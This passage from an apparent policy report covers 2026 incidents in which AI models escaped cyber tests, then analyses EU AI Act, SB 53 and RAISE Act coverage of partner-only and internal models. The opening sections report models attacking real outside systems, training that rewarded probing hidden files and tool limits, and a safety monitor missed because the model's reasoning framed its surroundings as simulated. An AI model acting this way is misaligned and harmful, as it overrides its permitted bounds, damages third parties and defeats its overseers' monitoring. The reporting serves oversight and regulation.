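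The test environments also don't explain everything the models did. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 shown the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to read it as real.

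Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) reached a similar result when they replicated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* reports that the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It reports similar results for other developers' models. The difficulty of the task doesn't fully explain the attacks, because in some of the original runs the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

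Newer models do better but still fail often. In Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Those two models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do it on the real internet. Proper isolation would have prevented most of the harm in these incidents, but the models would still have had a tendency to take harmful actions, which matters because Anthropic supplies Mythos models to partners.

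### How far the results apply to partners

The incidents show that a model can harm outsiders before its public release, even if its developer never plans to release it. They are little evidence of how often vetted partners cause harm, because testers told the models to attack something, gave them very hard or impossible tasks, and removed protections, none of which a bank would do on purpose when scanning its own code.

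Rates vary widely even between tests. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of its runs, while Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI gave every agent internet access and the same difficult challenge, whereas Anthropic searched a wide mix of tests, most of them probably sealed. Calculating a comparable rate for partners would require counting their tasks and the violations among them, which the developer is best placed to do.

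Partners use the model under conditions somewhere between these tests and public use. AISI stressed that its configuration was not commercially available. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* noted that Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 without Fable 5's safety classifiers (automatic filters). Anthropic found that those classifiers would have blocked its three original incidents.

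Partners may have other safeguards. Anthropic's tool for blocking dangerous autonomous actions in its programming product, Claude Code, would have stopped two of the three incidents. Clear limits on the task should also help. When researchers added hints that an attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. A partner that states exactly which systems the model may touch is probably safer than these tests were, although, judging by Mythos 5's record, instructions alone are not enough.

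Other incidents may also have gone undetected or unreported. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems, and the company found it only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, which few partners could do, and found nothing else as severe. Soares reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that OpenAI had not filed a required report with the EU about a May incident in which its models reached RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. The EU has since sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin.

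### Errors that carry over into the next model

OpenAI's investigation offers some evidence of how errors compound. Reinforcement learning is a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, including cheating that nobody catches. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more inclined to do the same in the cybersecurity tests.

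That happened within the training of one model. The error would reach a successor only if the model passed it on, for example by writing flawed training tasks or approving another model's cheating. The second possibility is realistic. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning and look for sabotage or reckless behaviour, on records of its incidents. They missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the model's surroundings as simulated. Developers can't easily replace such checks with human ones, given the number of records involved. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million in its wider search.

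These incidents don't show an error growing from one generation of models to the next, though that is a plausible risk. Anthropic found that the biased reasoning behind the Mythos 5 incident had generally become less common across its released models, and that more alignment training reduced it further.

### Dangerous findings

Restricted or internal work can also produce knowledge that is dangerous in itself. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking, messages and software updates, and told the US government about them. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on December 5, 2026, they wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The New York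 Times had reported that the US National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research and confine further work to a small team, but the companies did not announce a pause in their statement.

Controls on a model do not fully address this problem. Once someone has copied a mathematical result, the developer can't recall it, even by cutting off a partner's access to the hosted model. A weakness in a widely used cryptographic method is also harder to fix than an ordinary software flaw, which one vendor can usually patch. Many organisations may have to replace the method, which can take years.

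Keeping a weakness secret also can't stop other researchers from finding it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If Goldwasser is right, restricting the findings only allows time to replace the affected methods, and the companies will have to tell enough outside experts for that work to begin.

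## When does the EU AI Act apply to a model that is not publicly released?

The EU AI Act probably covers a model that a developer supplies to even one partner in Europe. Its rules for general-purpose models apply once a developer places a model on the Union market, which does not require a public release. It is much less clear whether the Act covers a model that only its developer uses.

No court has ruled on how these provisions apply to an unreleased model. The fullest official interpretation is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online overview, the July 2026 amendments to the Act delayed duties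 for high-risk systems and added two prohibited practices, but did not roll back any rules already in force.

### What counts as market placement

Article 3(9) defines "placing on the market" as first making an AI system or general-purpose AI model available on the Union market. Under Article 3(10), "making available" means supplying it for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. Placement happens only once, so if a developer supplies a model to a partner in Berlin and to another in Paris a month later, the model is already on the market when the Paris partner gets it.

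Article 3(11) defines "putting into service", a term that covers AI systems but not models. A company puts a system into service when it supplies it for first use to a deployer (the Act's term for anyone who uses a system under their own authority) or for the company's own use in the Union.

Under Article 2(1), which uses these definitions, the Act covers any company that places a system or a general-purpose model on the Union market, or puts a system into service in the Union, wherever the company is based. It also covers deployers in the Union, and foreign providers and deployers whose system's output is used in the Union. The provisions on deployers and output cover only systems. This limit matters because the Act's systemic-risk duties apply to models.

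None of these definitions sets a minimum number of customers. The Commission's examples of market placement include copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure, which involves a single customer. The Commission also treats a model as placed on the market when its developer first makes it available to "a downstream actor" in the Union. Supplying a model to a few chosen partners for payment can therefore count as placing it on the market.

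The Commission's other examples are:

- supply through a software library, an API or a cloud service
- a download from a public repository
- a physical copy
- a chatbot on the web or a mobile app that contains the model
- certain internal uses by the developer

Deciding whether a supply is "on the Union market" is harder. The Commission's examples illustrate forms of supply, but almost all of them repeat that phrase without explaining which forms reach Europe. Pistillo also considers the phrase unclear. According to the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product law, a supply counts only if the product is intended for end use on the Union market. A hosted model never physically crosses a border, so the best evidence of that intention is probably in the contract, the user accounts and the bills.

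### Twelve firms and an office in Dublin

Suppose a Californian developer trains a model using more than 10^25 operations and sells access through a cloud service to twelve American firms. Eleven work only in the United States. The twelfth is a New York bank whose security engineers in Dublin use the model to check the bank's software.

The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, and this one easily qualifies. The developer supplies the model under its own name, for money, through one of the listed channels. The developer's location doesn't matter. The remaining issue is whether the supply counts as being on the Union market because the bank has engineers in Dublin.

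The Act probably applies if a New York bank's engineers in Dublin log in to the developer's service under a contract that allows it, because the developer is then supplying the model for use in Ireland. The developer could object that its customer is in New York and that the bank chose to take the model to Europe. But in a similar case, where a developer supplies a model outside the Union and the customer builds it into a system that it puts into service inside the Union, the Commission treats the model as placed on the Union market and the original developer as its provider, unless the developer clearly excluded such use. Under that rule, the Act would cover the developer if the New York office built the model into a code-scanning tool and gave that tool to its Dublin engineers.

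The result is different if the Dublin engineers only read reports that their colleagues in New York made with the model. The bank would then be using an AI system's output in the Union, which Article 2(1) brings under the rules for systems. The rules for models probably wouldn't apply, because nobody would have supplied the model in the Union.

The Act can apply even if the developer charges nothing, because Article 3(10) expressly includes free supply. The supply must still be part of a commercial activity, which the Blue Guide interprets broadly as supply in a business-related context. A developer that gives a bank free credits in the hope of a sale or useful feedback easily meets that description.

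**Access blocked in the EU.** The developer can avoid becoming the provider by excluding use on the Union market in a "clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' systems. A contract term backed by a technical block would be strong evidence of this exclusion, but much weaker evidence if the developer knows the Dublin engineers are bypassing the block. If the bank ignores the exclusion and puts a system containing the model into service in Dublin, the Commission would treat the bank as the model's provider. The bank would then have duties it could hardly fulfil, since it didn't train the model and may not have access to its weights.

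In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS considers it unclear whether the Act applies to a model that is blocked for European users but used elsewhere to hack software in the EU. The best argument that it does is the Act's provision on output. But that provision covers AI systems, not models, and a break-in in Europe doesn't show that anyone supplied the model there.

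**Access only for evaluation.** If the bank tests the model on dummy code and sends the results to the developer, the developer can argue that it has supplied nothing for use and is still doing research before market entry. The argument weakens once the bank uses the model's findings to fix its real software, because the bank is then getting ordinary business value from the product, and the Act has no exception for models labeled as previews.

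**Use by the developer alone.** If the developer cancels all twelve contracts and keeps the model for its own staff, the arguments that the Act applies are much more contested.

### Does Mythos meet the test?

Public evidence about where partners use Mythos is incomplete. Anthropic has not named most of its partners, and in September 2026 the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But at least one EU body, ENISA, got access that month. If ENISA only evaluates the model, Anthropic could still dispute that this access counts as supply for use.

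Anthropic's products make the Act more likely to apply. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and makes that system available on the market. Claude Security, which runs on Mythos, is such a system. If European customers can buy it, Anthropic has placed Mythos on the market, even though those customers receive only Claude Security's findings.

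The public release of the Fable models may be enough to bring Mythos 5 under the Act. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run, the main stage of training, as the same model. Because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, selling Fable in Europe would, on the Commission's reading, also place Mythos 5 on the market. The same reasoning would cover a version that only Anthropic's staff use, if it came from the same pre-training run.

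This interpretation removes much of the practical uncertainty about restricted versions of public models. It doesn't help with a new model that has no public version, such as Mythos Preview at launch. A developer could also challenge it in court by arguing that two versions with very different abilities or safeguards are different models.

### Why internal models are harder to cover than internal systems

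A developer that gives an internal coding agent to its staff in Dublin has fairly clearly put an AI system into service for its own use in the Union. The definition of an AI system doesn't depend on whether users are inside or outside the company. Pistillo adds that the Dublin staff could count as deployers in the Union. The Act could apply even if the agent ran only in California, provided that staff in Dublin used the agent's research results.

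Models are different because Article 2(1) has no equivalent rule for putting a model into service. The difference makes some sense for a model treated as a component. According to the Commission, models are regulated partly because companies that build products on them need to understand what they can do, and a model that never leaves its developer has no such customers. But this reasoning doesn't explain the rules on systemic risk, because a dangerous model can harm outsiders even if nobody builds a product on it.

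Developers can draw two more arguments from the text. Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. And under Recital 97, the duties for a model should begin once it is on the market. A recital is part of a law's preamble, which explains the law but doesn't impose rules.

Pistillo offers two ways around the problem. One relies on the model being built into a system, and the other on reading "placing on the market" broadly.

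### Building the model into a system

Pistillo's stronger argument relies on the same sentence of Recital 97 that applies to Claude Security. A model needs tools, permissions and computing power to be useful for work such as running experiments, and a developer that adds them has built an AI system. When the developer puts that system into service internally, the model inside it should count as placed on the market.

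Pistillo's example of such a system is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built from Gemini models. Google used it to improve its data centres, chip design and AI training, including the training of the models inside AlphaEvolve. Pistillo argues that very few useful internal models would fall outside the Act, because developers nearly always build them into systems before anyone uses them. Kwon and Casper also conclude that the Act covers general-purpose models once a developer integrates them into systems.

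Pistillo argues that the opposite reading would have the strange result of covering in-house systems built on narrow, weaker models but exempting those built on the most capable ones. That is a good objection to a blanket exemption for internal use, though lawmakers may have intended to regulate general-purpose models more lightly. Pistillo cites legal scholars who describe the duties for models as a "light" version of those for systems.

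A developer's own use of a system counts as putting it into service only if that use takes place in the Union. A developer whose European staff can use an internal agent therefore risks being covered by the Act, but one that confines the agent to its Californian office could argue that it has put nothing into service in the Union. If the Californian office shares the agent's output with an office in Dublin, the system might fall under the Act. However, Recital 97 mentions making a system available or putting it into service, not using its output, so the model could stay outside the Act even if the system is covered.

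### A broad reading of market placement

Pistillo also argues that a developer places a model on the market when it makes the model available for use in its own business. In the EU's deforestation law, the phrase "in the course of a commercial activity" includes a trader's use of goods in its own business. If the phrase means the same in the AI Act, a developer's supply of a model to its own staff could count as commercial.

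This stretches the word "market" a long way. It also makes the term "putting into service" almost redundant, since nearly everything a company does internally is related to its business. Pistillo acknowledges both problems and finds the integration argument more persuasive.

Pistillo cites the Commission's example of internal processes as support, but the quotation omits the example's conditions. The example covers internal processes only if they are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if they affect the rights of people in the Union. The guidelines therefore support treating some internal uses as market placement, but not all of them.

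### The exception for purely internal processes

The Commission's conditions come from another sentence of Recital 97, which is the strongest argument against Pistillo's position. Under that sentence, the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons (people rather than companies).

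Pistillo quotes this sentence in a footnote but gives it too little weight. The words "in any case" suggest that the exception applies even when the developer has built the model into a system. If so, Pistillo's integration argument would cover only internal uses that fail one of the exception's conditions.

| Internal use | Does the exception probably apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Summarising engineers' meeting notes** | Yes | Customers don't depend on it, and it normally affects nobody's rights |
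| **Studying a small model to learn how neural networks work** | Yes | No product or service depends on the work |
| **Screening job applicants** | No | It can affect applicants' rights |
| **Checking customers' prompts for misuse** | Probably not | The developer may be unable to offer its service safely without it |
| **Writing training code for the next public model** | Disputed | The answer depends on what "essential" means |

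The most important case in the table is the use of models to build their successors. A developer can argue that people wrote training code long before models did, so the model is convenient but not essential. It can also argue that the product is the next model, which doesn't exist yet. The argument that the model is essential gets stronger as developers automate more of the work. Kwon and Casper cite an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. If a company could no longer produce or maintain its commercial models without an internal one, it would be hard to argue that the internal model isn't essential. No court has decided how much a company must depend on a model for it to count as essential.

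The legal status of recitals adds to the uncertainty. The Court of Justice uses recitals to clarify a law but doesn't let them override its articles. Pistillo relies on this principle when discussing Recital 109, which seems to exempt more research than the articles do. The principle also weakens both sides of the argument about internal models, because the integration rule and the exception for internal processes appear only in Recital 97. If the Court disregarded them, it would have to decide whether a company can "supply" a model to itself. In the ordinary sense of the word it can't, so disregarding them would probably favour developers.

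The Act can probably cover an internal model, depending on how the model is used. Andrš (2026) also warns companies of this in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. The Act is most likely to apply when staff in the EU use the model in work that customers depend on, and least likely when the developer uses it only outside the EU for experiments unrelated to any product.

### The exemption for scientific research

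Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Most frontier models don't qualify because developers use them for many purposes. Recital 25 confirms that the Act still covers other systems even when people use them for research.

It is less clear whether the Act applies to a model built only for AI research, because the Act doesn't define scientific research. Recital 25 distinguishes it from product-oriented research, and Pistillo draws on EU chemicals law to tell the two apart. Under that law, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research develops or improves a product or production process and can take place in a pilot plant or at full scale.

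Pistillo takes two tests from this comparison, the scale of the work and its purpose. Training a small model to behave deceptively in order to study deception would probably count as scientific, as would training a model to help researchers understand its inner workings. Finding better ways to use computer chips for training would count as product-oriented, as would designing a training method to fix flaws in a current product.

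Purpose is a better test than scale for deciding whether a system qualifies for the scientific research exemption, though neither is reliable. Scientific research can be very large, as it is at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and EU data protection law interprets the term broadly enough to include privately funded work and technological development. Purpose is also hard to pin down, since a company may study a new kind of neural network out of curiosity and later build its next product on it. But a purpose test would deny the exemption to a system used mainly to speed up work on the next commercial model, whatever the company calls that work.

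A drafting problem in Article 2(6) could widen the exemption. The article mentions systems "or" models, so a developer might build an ordinary general-purpose model into a system used only for scientific research and claim the exemption for the system. Pistillo treats this as an open question.

The exemption can also fail to protect academics. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that researchers who publish their models and code online, as is normal practice, may fall under the Act, despite its stated aim of not interfering with science. A university team that shares a modest model could therefore be more clearly bound by the Act than a company that keeps a far more capable model to itself.

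### Research before market entry

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing and development on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo argues that internal deployment ends this exclusion, as external release does. On that view, training a model is excluded, but using the finished system in the company's daily work is not.

This seems to conflict with the Commission's statement to Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of pre-training until the model is retired. The two positions are compatible if the duties apply during development only to models that the developer has placed on the market or intends to place there. According to the EU AI Act Newsletter, a commentator named Farrell similarly argued that the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission,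 had a legal basis for some oversight of Mythos if Anthropic planned to deploy it in the EU.

This is awkward because a developer's duties can depend on its intentions. It could face duties during training if it plans a European release, but might face none if it plans to keep an equally dangerous model in-house.

### Is a restricted preview still research?

CMS suggested that Anthropic could probably rely on the exclusion for pre-market research in Article 2(8) if it needed to. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thought Project Glasswing probably wasn't testing of that kind.

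The research exclusion in Article 2(8) covers only work done before a model is placed on the market, so Glasswing may not qualify even if CMS is right about real-world testing. If paid supply to a European partner counts as placing the model on the market, the exclusion has already ended. Partners paid for the model or used credits, and fixed software with it that people were relying on. That looks like supply for use, even if Anthropic also learned from it. Google has a better argument for the 13 days in which vetted experts tried Gemini 4 Argon, because it was gathering feedback before a planned release. That argument would be weaker if any European tester used the model for ordinary work.

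The exclusion in Article 2(8) is narrower for real-world testing, but this doesn't by itself bring a model within the Act. If a developer tests a model on a live hospital network in Spain, it may be unable to rely on the exclusion. A regulator would still need to show that the developer had placed the model on the market or put a system into service.

### Does an escaped test count?

The dispute over the 2026 testing incidents centres on the same gap. The AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents. A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

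Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that it would be a stretch to treat an escaped agent as put into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts had not agreed how the AI Office can use its powers over a model that its developer is still testing.

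Scannell's reading fits the text better, at least if the escape is the only basis for applying the Act. Placing on the market and putting into service both require supply, and a company whose agent escapes by accident hasn't supplied it to anyone. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes an effect on the Union market, but that definition describes the danger of models the Act already covers and doesn't bring other models under it. The comparison with a virus is a good argument for changing the law, but it doesn't show that the current law covers the escape.

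The Commission has stronger arguments that don't depend on the escape. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models involved, was later released to the public. If Anthropic sells it in Europe, the Commission can argue that it is the same model throughout its lifecycle and that the duties extend to its testing. For a model that a company never meant to release, the Commission could look for evidence that staff in the EU were using it in their ordinary work. It would then have to show that the exception for purely internal processes doesn't apply.

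Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the AI Office could open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Even a successful case might not settle how the Act treats models that are never released, because the Commission could win against Anthropic on the ground that Opus 4.7 was a commercial product. OpenAI had not intended to release the model that did most of the damage in its incident. Unless that model shares a pre-training run with a model on sale in Europe, a case about it would require the courts to decide whether the Act covers internal use.

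## What does the EU AI Act require once it applies, and can it be enforced?

Once the EU AI Act applies, the developer of a partner-only model has nearly the same duties as the developer of a public one. It must notify the Commission, document the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model from theft. Internal use is harder to oversee because developers don't have to give regulators their most detailed report until a model reaches the market. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to inspect models and fine companies. By early December, it had only asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information.

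### The duties in order

A provider's first duty is to notify the Commission, and it can arise before the model is finished. Article 52 requires notification within two weeks of the model meeting the criteria for systemic risk, or of the provider learning that it will. The provider can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the criteria, but the Commission can reject the argument.

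The main criterion, the computation used in training, misses some models. *The EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, gives the example of a small "student" model that learns from a larger "teacher". The student can pick up many of the teacher's abilities, but the computation used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total. A developer could keep a powerful teacher in-house and sell only the student, and neither would clearly fall under the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designated the student. The briefing also points out that the category covers only general-purpose models, so a specialised model for finding software flaws could escape it. This gap probably doesn't help Google if its cyber models share a pre-training run with its general ones.

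Article 53 requires a provider to keep technical records for the AI Office, give information about the model to companies that build systems on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The provider must publish that summary even if only a dozen partners can use the model. A partner that only uses the developer's interface may not be entitled to the information given to companies that build the model into their own systems.

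Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from its development, sale or use
- track serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks. Article 55 mentions development, which helps the Commission argue that these duties start before release. But they bind only providers, and a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market.

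### The framework and the Model Report

The Act states these duties briefly. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, sets out how to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Slaughter and May note that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still take action against a company that follows it.

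One of the two central documents in the Code's safety chapter is the Safety and Security Framework, which describes how a company manages systemic risk across its models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the framework must set out when the company will test its models, the levels of risk it recognises, and its planned safeguards at each level. At least one of those levels must be higher than any the company's models have reached, and the company must forecast when a model will reach it.

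A company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Because the framework covers the company rather than a single model, a company that already has one may have little to add when it trains another.

The Model Report describes a particular model's behaviour, the risks the company found, the safeguards it chose, and the results of outside evaluations. The company must submit the report by the time it places the model on the market. The Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the company files an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The AI Office might therefore see the full report only after partners have started using the model.

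The Code does require safety work before then. During development, companies must run lighter tests at trigger points they set themselves, such as reaching a certain amount of training computation or giving more people access. They must complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market, and they may continue developing it only if they judge its risks acceptable. However, they normally report the results for a particular model in its Model Report.

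### What changes without public release

The table assumes that the partner-only model is on the EU market and that the internal model has no version there.

| Duty | Partner-only model | Internal model |
|---|---|---|
| **Notification** | Within two weeks of meeting the criteria, or of knowing the model will | Disputed if the company never plans to sell the model |
| **Documentation** | Complete before market placement; kept for ten years | No market date to trigger it |
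| **Training-content summary** | Public | None |
| **Framework** | In place at least two weeks before market placement | The company's existing framework may cover the model |
| **Model Report** | Due at market placement | Not due unless the internal use counts as market placement |
| **Security** | Until the company publishes or securely deletes the weights | The same, if the Act applies |

The Model Report could be especially useful for partner-only models. It must describe a model's versions and how their safeguards differ. If Anthropic treats Mythos and Fable as one model, the report should show the AI Office what partners can do that the public can't. The report must also describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models, so it can show earlier internal use.

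The public may learn much less, because companies need to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Monitoring also gets harder with fewer users, because many of the methods the Code suggests work best when many people can use a model. These methods include collecting user feedback, rewarding people who find faults, and watching social media and code repositories. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring companies to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable versions, including those with the fewest safeguards. A company does not have to do this if an equally safe model is already available. This requirement matters for a model like Mythos Preview, which independent researchers could not use.

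Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it for research all year and starts selling it in Europe the following January. The AI Office would receive the Model Report about a year after internal use began. If the company never sells the model, the report may never be due. The framework might show that the company expected to build such a model, but not what the finished model can do or what the company's staff have allowed it to do.

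The AI Office could ask, but only if it knew the model existed, and the company could reply that it is not the model's provider because it has never placed the model on the market. Even for models on sale, the AI Office depends on companies' own accounts. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, warns that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. Such checks matter even more for an internal model, because no outside users can notice that a claim is wrong.

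### What the Commission can do

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) links the Commission's main powers to three articles of the EU AI Act. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information, Article 92 lets it evaluate models, and Article 93 lets it require corrective measures, such as restricting a model, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and inspect and change the system's state while testing it. This access can match or exceed what the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also order the company to switch off logging that would show what the inspectors are doing. It could therefore test a partner version directly instead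 of relying on the safer public one.

The Commission can use these powers before it opens formal proceedings. It can also order interim measures at that stage, such as keeping a model off the market, if the case is urgent, involves a risk of serious harm, and the Commission has made a preliminary finding that the company broke the Act. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years to impose the fine, counted from when the conduct ended if it continued or recurred.

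The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is enough to matter even to a large developer.

Withdrawal and recall achieve little against an internal model, because it has no customers. The Commission could try to require better safeguards instead, but it would first have to establish that the Act covers the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The legal case for using that power is stronger if the company plans a European release.

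Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). A company could follow that advice and still use the system internally. Keeping it off the market would protect the public from misuse by customers, but might also let the company escape most of the Act's duties.

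### Who would do the checking?

The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that would use the new powers has 36 people. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These figures may count overlapping groups, so adding them could overstate the total.

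A few dozen specialists could examine a handful of models closely, but they couldn't follow every training run at every major developer. They can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and appoint outside evaluators. When choosing one, the Commission must consider any contract the evaluator had with the company or another provider in the previous 12 months. This reduces conflicts of interest but could make it harder to hire the people who know these models best.

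Martino Lena points out that companies largely decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. More staff would not solve this problem, because an inspector can confirm that a company ran its planned tests without learning whether it should have planned others. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The taxonomy would be more useful for partner-only models than for public ones, since outside researchers have fewer chances to test partner-only models.

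### The first information requests

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on July 31, two days before its powers took effect. The Commission sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on August 24. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

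*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the EU sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Most of them were probably not asked about safety. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the figure of 30 refers to questions about copyright, and that only some developers of the most advanced models received the safety questions. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in close contact with certain providers.

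The safety questions covered three topics:

- **Security:** how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model, and whether models run in environments they can't break out of
- **Outside evaluation:** how much access external testers get, and what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- **Monitoring:** how companies track the use of their models

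Security and outside evaluation matter for any model, released or not, but it is less clear whether monitoring covers models deployed only to partners. Euractiv describes the monitoring questions as concerning use after a model becomes available to the public, which would leave out partners. In an October speech, however, Virkkunen referred to monitoring how models are used, without mentioning public availability.

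Virkkunen did not name the recipients at first, but in October she confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies that she did not name. Both American companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin. In November, Uuk described a further request for information on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

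Unlike a voluntary exchange, a formal request has legal force. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine the company. Formal requests may be the Act's most practical tool for dealing with secret models, because the Commission can ask about a model without first proving that it is dangerous. A company could still contest a request about a model it has never placed on the market.

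As of December 6, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings over the incidents. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). This suggests the Commission had not yet used its power to inspect either company's models. In May, before it had that power, a Commission spokesperson told reporters that the EU would obtain access to Mythos if it needed to, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

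The emerging case could test how far Article 55 applies to development. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, although lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such research.

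## What do California and New York require?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are clearer than EU law about unreleased models. Both count supplying a model to a single outside organisation as deployment, and both expressly cover a developer's use of its own models, but the duties on in-house use are much lighter. A developer must publish a report on a model it supplies to partners, but it can use a model in-house without telling the public that it exists.

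### Which developers count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

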